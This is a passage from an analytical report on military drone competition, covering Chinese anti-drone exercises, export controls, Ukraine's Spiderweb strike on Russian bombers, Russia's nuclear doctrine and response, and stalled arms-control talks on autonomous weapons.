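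Chinese observers have been blunter than Russian officials about Russia's failings. The 2023 article in the Chinese regulator's publication said that Russian air defences had been unprepared for Ukraine's growing drone attacks, and that Russia's own drones flew too low and carried too little. The article could be this blunt because it drew a lesson for China without blaming any Chinese general.

### American writing on Chinese drones

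American officials have paid more attention to the sophistication of China's drones than to their number, as in the Pentagon's report for 2025. According to ISW, the Pentagon had already judged in 2023 that China was prioritizing AI-enabled autonomy for its uncrewed systems. *China Accelerates Modernization* (2025), a US Army intelligence paper, is mainly concerned with what the PLA is learning from Ukraine, which the paper calls a real-world "laboratory". The most alarming claims about mass production, such as a billion drones a year, come from outside the government.

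Research for the armed forces focuses more on Taiwan. Ditter warns that American forces defending the island could face Chinese drones launched from land, ships and aircraft, including autonomous swarms. McCauley expects that if the PLA did turn to large numbers of drones, its adversaries would have to spend more on cheap defences. Neither suggests that Chinese drones could disarm the United States. Both studies carry disclaimers that they don't represent official policy, but the questions the Navy and Army pay researchers to study give some idea of what worries them.

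American writers generally treat Chinese drones as a threat within a single theatre of war. There is good reason to doubt that this view is universal, because the Pentagon's annual report does not mention cheap drones, and officials who saw them as a decisive danger to Taiwan would presumably have discussed them prominently. Other officials may fear a wider threat. General Marks has promised a "generational military advantage", and if American officials think AI and drones could give their own country such a lead, some of them must worry that China could get it first.

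American analysts can also mistake their own assumptions for facts about China. Ditter cites a financial report on a Chinese drone maker as a sign that China's military drone budget may have grown significantly, from about 6 billion yuan ($840 million) in 2023 to more than 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) by the end of 2025. The report bases the first figure on the assumption that China spends about the same share of its defence budget on drones as the United States, 0.4 per cent. That share of China's official 2023 defence budget, about 1.55 trillion yuan, is 6.2 billion yuan. The 2023 figure is therefore not evidence of what the PLA actually bought.

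## What rivals do: countermeasures, export controls and nuclear signals

A navy's training schedule is better evidence of what its commanders fear than its government's public statements. Weeks spent practising against drones leave less time for other training, while a Chinese spokesman can tell American planners to go to hell without giving anything up.

Governments seriously alarmed by a rival's programme have responded with force, sabotage and diplomacy. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. Stuxnet, malicious software that most experts trace to the United States and Israel, wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line between their leaders. A government that thought a rival's drones could disarm it would have reason to try sabotage or urgent diplomacy, or to change its nuclear forces. If it saw the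 drones as ordinary competition, it would probably copy them and buy defences. If it saw a threat confined to one region, it would probably concentrate its countermeasures there.

### China's defences against drones

On 4 January 2026, Chinese state television showed a navy unit starting its training year with a drill against drone attacks. A "blue force" playing the enemy sent drones in several waves, very low over the water, and the defenders responded with shipborne missiles and other interceptors. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), who follow the PLA for the Asia Society, an American non-profit, think the most noteworthy change is that drone warfare is now part of the PLA's annual training requirements. Earlier training had consisted of one-off exercises. A yearly requirement is stronger evidence of concern than a single exercise, because it takes time from other training every year.

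The army held a harder exercise in the Gobi Desert that autumn. Feng (2026), in *China's state television airs rare footage of PLA anti-drone laser, microwave equipment*, describes how a brigade's radar detected a dense swarm approaching at very low altitude. The troops used lasers and microwave weapons to break up the swarm, sent interceptor drones after those that got through, and then fired anti-aircraft guns at the rest. The referees announced that the enemy had found the brigade's position, so the troops had to pack up, move, camouflage their weapons again and carry on into the night.

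China's truck-mounted Hurricane 3000 microwave weapon can stop small drones up to three kilometres away, according to its maker, Norinco. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers that distance in a minute, and a jet-powered one at 500 kilometres an hour takes about 22 seconds. The weapon would therefore have to disable many drones at once, and the ability to do so is the main attraction of microwaves. Zhang Xuefeng, a military commentator on the broadcast, also complained that missiles cost too much compared with the cheap drones they shoot down, as American analysts do.

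The naval exercise fits the theatre reading well, because a fleet crossing the Taiwan Strait would face waves of low-flying drones. The desert exercise points less clearly to Taiwan. The brigade belongs to the 75th Group Army, part of China's Southern Theatre Command, while the Eastern Theatre Command would lead a war over Taiwan. Any modern army would want these defences after watching Ukraine, and India also has drones. One televised exercise can't show where China is putting most of its equipment.

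The timing also suggests that American programmes were only one of the causes. Norinco displayed the Hurricane 3000 in November 2024, 15 months after Hicks announced Replicator, but such weapons usually take longer than that to develop. Defense One's *China's counter-UAV efforts reveal more than technological advancement* (2025) links the upgrades to lessons from Ukraine and the South China Sea. The way Chinese army units are developing defences also looks more like an army adapting to a new weapon than a government responding to an emergency. Brigades are experimenting with their own defences, and analysts worry that they are duplicating one another's work, according to The Star's *How are Chinese infantry units training to survive drone-filled battlefields?* (2026).

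### China's own swarms

China is also developing the kind of drones it fears. Besides the test in which one soldier directed more than 200 drones, the state-owned company CETC says it has a system that lets one person control 96. Its engineers claim the drones can finish a mission together "even with zero signal". FPRI finds this more believable because Chinese civilian companies have made similar claims, but those companies also have products to sell, so their claims add little evidence.

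The Washington Times (2025) quotes a more measured report from the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a research centre of the US Air Force. It judges that the PLA's swarm tactics are probably more mature than its plans for crewed and uncrewed weapons to fight together, though "neither is fully realized". Ditter adds that China has mostly lagged behind the leading military powers in swarm research and intends to speed up. Trying to catch up in a technology that others already have is what we would expect from ordinary military competition. Taiwan would still have reason to worry, because it would be the first place to face the resulting weapons.

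China already uses individual drones to test Taiwan's reactions. In January 2026 a PLA reconnaissance drone briefly entered the airspace of Pratas, a small island that Taiwan controls. Taiwan responded with radio warnings, and the PLA described its flights there as routine training. The incident fits Lin-Greenberg's finding that governments take more risks with drones and respond more mildly to them.

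### Export controls and bans

On 31 July 2023, China's commerce ministry announced that exporters would need licences for some drone engines, infrared cameras, lasers, radios and anti-drone equipment. It also barred them from selling any civil drone they knew was for military use. Hicks announced Replicator four weeks later, so the rules can't have been a reaction to it. The ministry presented them as a way to keep civil drones out of wars. But the Russian decoy drone Ukrainian intelligence examined in 2025 was full of Chinese parts, so either enforcement is weak or Beijing tolerates the trade.

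In October 2024, Beijing imposed sanctions on three American companies over arms sales to Taiwan. One was Skydio, a leading American maker of small drones, which said its only customer in Taiwan was the fire service. Skydio lost its Chinese battery supply and had to ration customers to one battery per drone. This was a theatre dispute in that it was over Taiwan, although the firefighters' drones posed no threat.

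China's greatest leverage is its control of the materials in electric motors. In April 2025, during a dispute over President Trump's tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven rare-earth metals and for magnets containing them. Two of these metals, dysprosium and terbium, help magnets keep their strength when a motor gets hot. In October China announced wider rules that would in principle have refused licences to foreign armed forces, but in November it suspended them for a year as part of a trade truce.

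If Beijing expected American drones to leave it at Washington's mercy, it would be unlikely to give up one of its best ways of slowing their production in exchange for a trade deal. But it may also have held back because cutting off supplies completely would push the United States to build its own magnet industry sooner.

The US Congress barred the Pentagon from buying Chinese drones in 2019 and extended the ban to the rest of the federal government in 2023. In between, the Commerce Department restricted American exports to DJI, citing surveillance inside China. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which approves radio equipment, stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones and important parts. The rule applied to products from friendly countries as well as China, but left existing models legal.

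These bans are costly for police forces and farmers who rely on cheap Chinese drones. But the bans mainly address spying, dependence on a rival's factories and the weakness of American manufacturers. The United States could worry about all three without fearing that Chinese drones will disarm it.

Washington's restrictions on AI chips are closer to the worry behind MAIM. Since October 2022, the United States has limited sales to China of the advanced chips needed to train large AI models. These limits do little to slow drone production, because an attack drone can use a far cheaper chip, like the one investigators found in the Russian Molniya. In trade policy, at least, American officials have treated frontier AI and cheap drones as separate problems.

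### Ukraine's attack on Russia's bombers

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine used small drones to destroy aircraft that Russia could use in a nuclear war. Ukrainian agents had smuggled 117 FPV drones into Russia and hidden them in trucks, according to Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* They used Russia's mobile phone network to launch the drones remotely. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said that software took over when some drones lost their signal. The operation, called Spiderweb, took about 18 months to prepare.

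The Ukrainian statement named four air bases as targets, and other accounts add a fifth, Ukrainka, in the Far East. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, found that all the confirmed losses were at two of these bases, Belaya in Siberia and Olenya in the Arctic.

Estimates of the damage differ widely. Meduza's *Ukraine’s ‘Spiderweb’ operation damaged 40 Russian aircraft, destroying at least 10–13* (2025) reports a NATO official's estimate, and bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed* reports an American estimate. A National Security Journal article gives Russia's version.

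| Who made the estimate | Aircraft hit | Aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| The SBU | 41 | First said all 41; a later Ukrainian assessment had at least ten bombers |
| A senior NATO official | 40 | At least 10 to 13 |
| American officials | About 20 | 10 or 11 |
| Janes, a defence publisher | At least 22 heavily damaged or destroyed | No separate figure |
| Liang | No separate figure | 12: seven Tu-95MS, four Tu-22M3 and one An-12 |
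| The Russian government | Fires at two bases | None acknowledged |

Much of the disagreement disappears when aircraft that were hit are counted separately from those that were destroyed. Most independent estimates put the number destroyed at around a dozen, or roughly one for every ten drones. Only the seven Tu-95MS bombers were a type that counted towards the limits in New START, the last treaty restricting American and Russian nuclear forces. The Tu-22M3 has a shorter range, and the An-12 is a cargo plane.

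Stanford FSI's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* quotes an analyst's remark that a $500 drone had destroyed a bomber worth tens of millions of dollars. The $500 figure excludes the trucks, the agents, the drones that missed and a year and a half of work. The exchange still strongly favoured Ukraine, because Russia no longer makes the Tu-95 and is slow to build the newer Tu-160. Russia's air force was due to receive four modernised Tu-160s in 2025 and had received two by early January 2026.

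### How much of Russia's deterrent was at risk

Russia had about 52 Tu-95MS bombers before the attack and 45 afterwards, according to *Russian nuclear forces, 2026*, a table by Kristensen and colleagues. That is a loss of 13 per cent, far below the 34 per cent of Russia's cruise-missile bombers that the SBU claimed to have hit.

The loss was smaller still as a share of the whole nuclear force. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate how many long-range nuclear warheads Russia has ready for use:

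| Where the warheads are | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 892 | 50% |
| Submarines | 704 | 39% |
| Bomber bases | 200 | 11% |
| Total | 1,796 | 100% |

If Ukraine had destroyed every bomber in Russia and every warhead stored beside them, Russia would still have had nearly 1,600 warheads on missiles. The attack hurt Russia but did not come close to removing its second-strike capability. Bombers are the easiest part of a nuclear force to hit with small drones, because they stand in the open at known airfields. A small drone can't do the same damage to a missile in a concrete silo or a submarine at sea.

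American commanders still took notice. The day after the attack, General David Allvin, then head of the US Air Force, said the United States might well ask what it would do if someone attacked it in the same way.

### What Russia's nuclear doctrine says about drones

In November 2024, Russia published a new version of its nuclear deterrence policy, which lists five conditions under which the country might use nuclear weapons. One condition, which covers drones, is "reliable data on the massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means" that cross the Russian border. These weapons include aircraft, cruise missiles and "unmanned, hypersonic and other aerial vehicles".

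Read literally, this condition is met by Ukraine most nights. By Russia's count, Ukraine launched about 200 long-range drones a day at Russian targets in the first half of 2026. Russia has not used nuclear weapons in response, so the clause evidently gives Moscow the option without committing it to act. The clause also doesn't specify how many drones make a launch "massive".

Spiderweb didn't meet the condition, because agents brought the drones across the border in trucks and launched them inside Russia. It fits better under another condition, which covers enemy actions against critically important state or military sites whose loss would disrupt Russia's ability to respond with nuclear weapons. Moscow could have argued that bomber bases qualify, but the argument would have been weak because Russia still had warheads on missiles.

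Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that Russia's nuclear doctrine is aimed at the United States and meant to prevent a world war, so it doesn't apply to attacks like Spiderweb in a local conventional war. Ifri (2025), a French research institute, sees the lower threshold for nuclear use as part of an effort to make Russian threats believable again after Western countries kept helping Ukraine. On either account, the drone clause is mostly a warning to NATO. A thousand drones approaching Russia might be clearing a path for nuclear missiles if they were American, but not if they were Ukrainian, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons.

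### What Russia did after the attack

Some Russians wanted a drastic response. The military bloggers Dva Majora (Two Majors) proposed telling Ukraine to surrender or face strategic nuclear weapons, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Caught in the Spider's Web*. Others focused on Britain, accusing it of helping with the attack.

The government's response was much milder. Russian negotiators met Ukrainian ones in Istanbul the next day, as planned. *Russian retribution for daring Ukrainian strike is postponed. Perhaps indefinitely*, from the Norwegian peace research institute PRIO, notes that officials said almost nothing about the lost bombers. On 6 June, Russia fired more than 400 drones and about 40 missiles at Ukraine and called this a response to "terrorist acts". But according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*, Russia had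 already sent 472 drones the night before Spiderweb, so the supposed retaliation was about the size of a heavy raid Russia would probably have launched anyway.

Russia rearranged its bombers after the attack. Kristensen and colleagues tracked them in satellite images and found most of the Tu-95s at Ukrainka, with only one or two at each of three other bases. The Tu-160s no longer used Belaya, and small groups appeared at bases as far away as Anadyr, near Alaska. Russia had already moved most of its bombers out of Engels, a base closer to Ukraine, because of earlier drone attacks. It also seems to have stopped modernising a nuclear storage bunker there.

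Drones caused at least some of these changes to nuclear forces, and such changes are one sign that a rival fears decisive superiority. But Russia had a more ordinary reason to make them. The same bombers launch conventional cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities, so Russia needed to protect them for the current war even if nobody in Moscow was worried about a nuclear one. Putting most of the Tu-95s at a single base is also an odd way to prepare for an American first strike, which could destroy them all at once.

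The precautions at Rybachy, a nuclear submarine base on Russia's Pacific coast, are harder to explain in this way. Russia reportedly built a drone control centre there in 2025, with nets to stop attacking drones. The base is more than 7,000 kilometres from Ukraine, so the nets make most sense against small drones that agents or a ship might launch nearby. Someone in the Russian navy evidently thinks drones could damage a missile submarine in port. But nets are cheap, and Russia would need much stronger defences if it expected to lose its whole deterrent.

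Russia had stronger measures available. When New START expired in February 2026, Russia could have begun loading more warheads onto its missiles and bombers, eventually deploying up to 60 per cent more. Arming the bombers would have taken only hours or days. Instead, Moscow said it would keep to the treaty's limits for now. Putin called in December 2024 for Russia's shorter-range nuclear forces to stay on constant alert, but Kristensen and colleagues have seen no sign that Russia normally keeps warheads on those weapons.

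Russia's leaders have long feared that American missile defences could one day stop a Russian retaliatory strike, and this fear is part of the reason for a nuclear modernisation programme that has lasted decades. Moscow has not responded to any drone programme in a similar way.

### Other strikes near nuclear forces

Ukraine had used drones against nuclear-related targets in Russia before Spiderweb. In December 2022 its drones reached the Engels air base and damaged two aircraft, one of them a Tu-95. In May 2024 they damaged a radar station at Armavir, in southern Russia, that watches for incoming nuclear missiles. The radar was arguably a more dangerous target than a bomber, because a country that can't see whether missiles are coming might assume that they are. American officials told Kyiv they were concerned. Russia did not respond to either attack with nuclear weapons.

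Moscow's clearest nuclear signal tied to drones followed a later incident. In December 2025, Russia accused Ukraine of sending 91 drones at one of Putin's residences, which Kyiv denied. In January, Russia fired an Oreshnik, a nuclear-capable missile, at western Ukraine without a nuclear warhead and said it was responding to the attack. Western officials doubted that Ukraine had attacked the residence, so Russia may have wanted a pretext for a launch that would also frighten Europe. Russia's complaint was about Putin's safety, not about losing its nuclear deterrent.

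By the summer of 2026, commentators in Russian media were asking whether Russia should answer Ukrainian strikes with nuclear weapons. According to the Kyiv Independent, Zelensky said European leaders had told him that China responded with almost an ultimatum, ruling out any nuclear use. This was a secondhand account of a private message, and Zelensky had an interest in suggesting that Beijing was restraining Moscow. If the story is true, China took the nuclear talk seriously enough to intervene, though it was worried about Russia's response rather than Ukraine's drones.

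China's nuclear build-up is easy to misread in the same way, as a response to American drones. Analysts found more than 300 new Chinese missile silos in satellite images in 2021, two years before Replicator, so fear of American drones can't have been the reason for them, even if a Chinese general claimed today that it was.

### Why Russia may have held back

A commentary from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argues that analysts overemphasize the risk that a country will use nuclear weapons after a conventional attack on its nuclear forces. Russia's restraint after Spiderweb supports this view, but that restraint has several possible explanations, which lead to different predictions about the next attack.

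Moscow may have tolerated the loss because Russian leaders regarded bombers taking part in the war as fair targets, whatever they said about terrorism. If so, they would probably tolerate another attack on bombers but not one on missile submarines, which play no part in bombing Ukraine. Open Nuclear Network's *Beyond Borders, Below Thresholds* warns that the mild response could lead Kyiv to think that submarine and missile bases are also safe to attack. That inference would be risky because Russia's deterrent depends less on bombers than on submarines and missiles.

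Russia may also have had no good way to respond. It was already attacking Ukraine with hundreds of drones a night, so it could do little more with conventional weapons. A nuclear strike to avenge a dozen aircraft might have ended China's support and brought NATO into the war. A government in this position could be furious and still do very little, so its restraint wouldn't show that it considered the attack acceptable. It might also respond much more strongly later, once it had a suitable weapon.

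Secrecy probably helped too. Officials who barely admit a loss are under less pressure to avenge it, and Russian censorship confined most criticism to a few angry bloggers.

Spiderweb is reassuring about the danger of automatic escalation, but none of this shows how a nuclear power would react to drones from another nuclear power. Russia could be sure that no Ukrainian missiles would follow to destroy its remaining nuclear forces. If American drones destroyed a dozen Chinese bombers or mobile missile launchers during a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing would have to wonder whether a larger attack was coming. China also has far fewer warheads than Russia, so each loss would matter more.

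### Talks on autonomous weapons and offers of limits

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The talks work by consensus, so any one state can block an agreement. In 2019 the diplomats produced eleven nonbinding principles. They then worked on a draft text for a possible agreement and were due to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026.

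No single state can block a vote in the UN General Assembly, but the Assembly can't impose rules on its members. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a resolution calling for further talks on autonomous weapons, and three, including Russia, voted against it. The United States joined Russia in voting against a similar resolution in November 2025. With two of the main drone powers opposed, a binding agreement that included them looked unlikely going into 2026.

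Even a successful treaty of this kind would do little to limit mass production. The talks concern only autonomous weapons, so a country could follow every rule under discussion and still build ten million drones with human pilots or terminal guidance.

Limits on range have a better precedent. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty defined a cruise missile broadly, as an unmanned weapon that flies on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight path. Russia later complained that large American armed drones broke this rule. The United States replied that they were aircraft because they returned and flew again. That argument would not have applied to a one-way attack drone with a range of 1,000 kilometres. The United States left the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of breaking it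 with a new missile, so the treaty no longer restricts either country's long-range drones.

In April 2025 Zelensky proposed that Ukraine and Russia stop attacking civilian infrastructure with long-range drones and missiles for at least 30 days, but Moscow did not agree. The proposal would still have allowed attacks on military airfields, and it was more a step towards a ceasefire than a plan for controlling drones. None of the four countries has made a well-known offer to cap the number of drones it builds.

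In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's nuclear limits for a year after the treaty expired, if the United States did too. The limits covered long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads. Putin did not ask to include drones, though three months earlier drones had destroyed seven of the bombers that the treaty counted. An American official later turned the offer down and called the treaty a "bad deal".

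Governments may not have offered to limit drones because they aren't very frightened of them, or because they see no way to enforce a limit. Inspectors can count bombers on a runway, but they can't search every workshop in Ukraine or every electronics factory in Shenzhen. A promise not to attack nuclear bases would be easier to check, because everyone would notice a violation. But Ukraine has little reason to make such a promise while bombers from those bases are attacking its cities.
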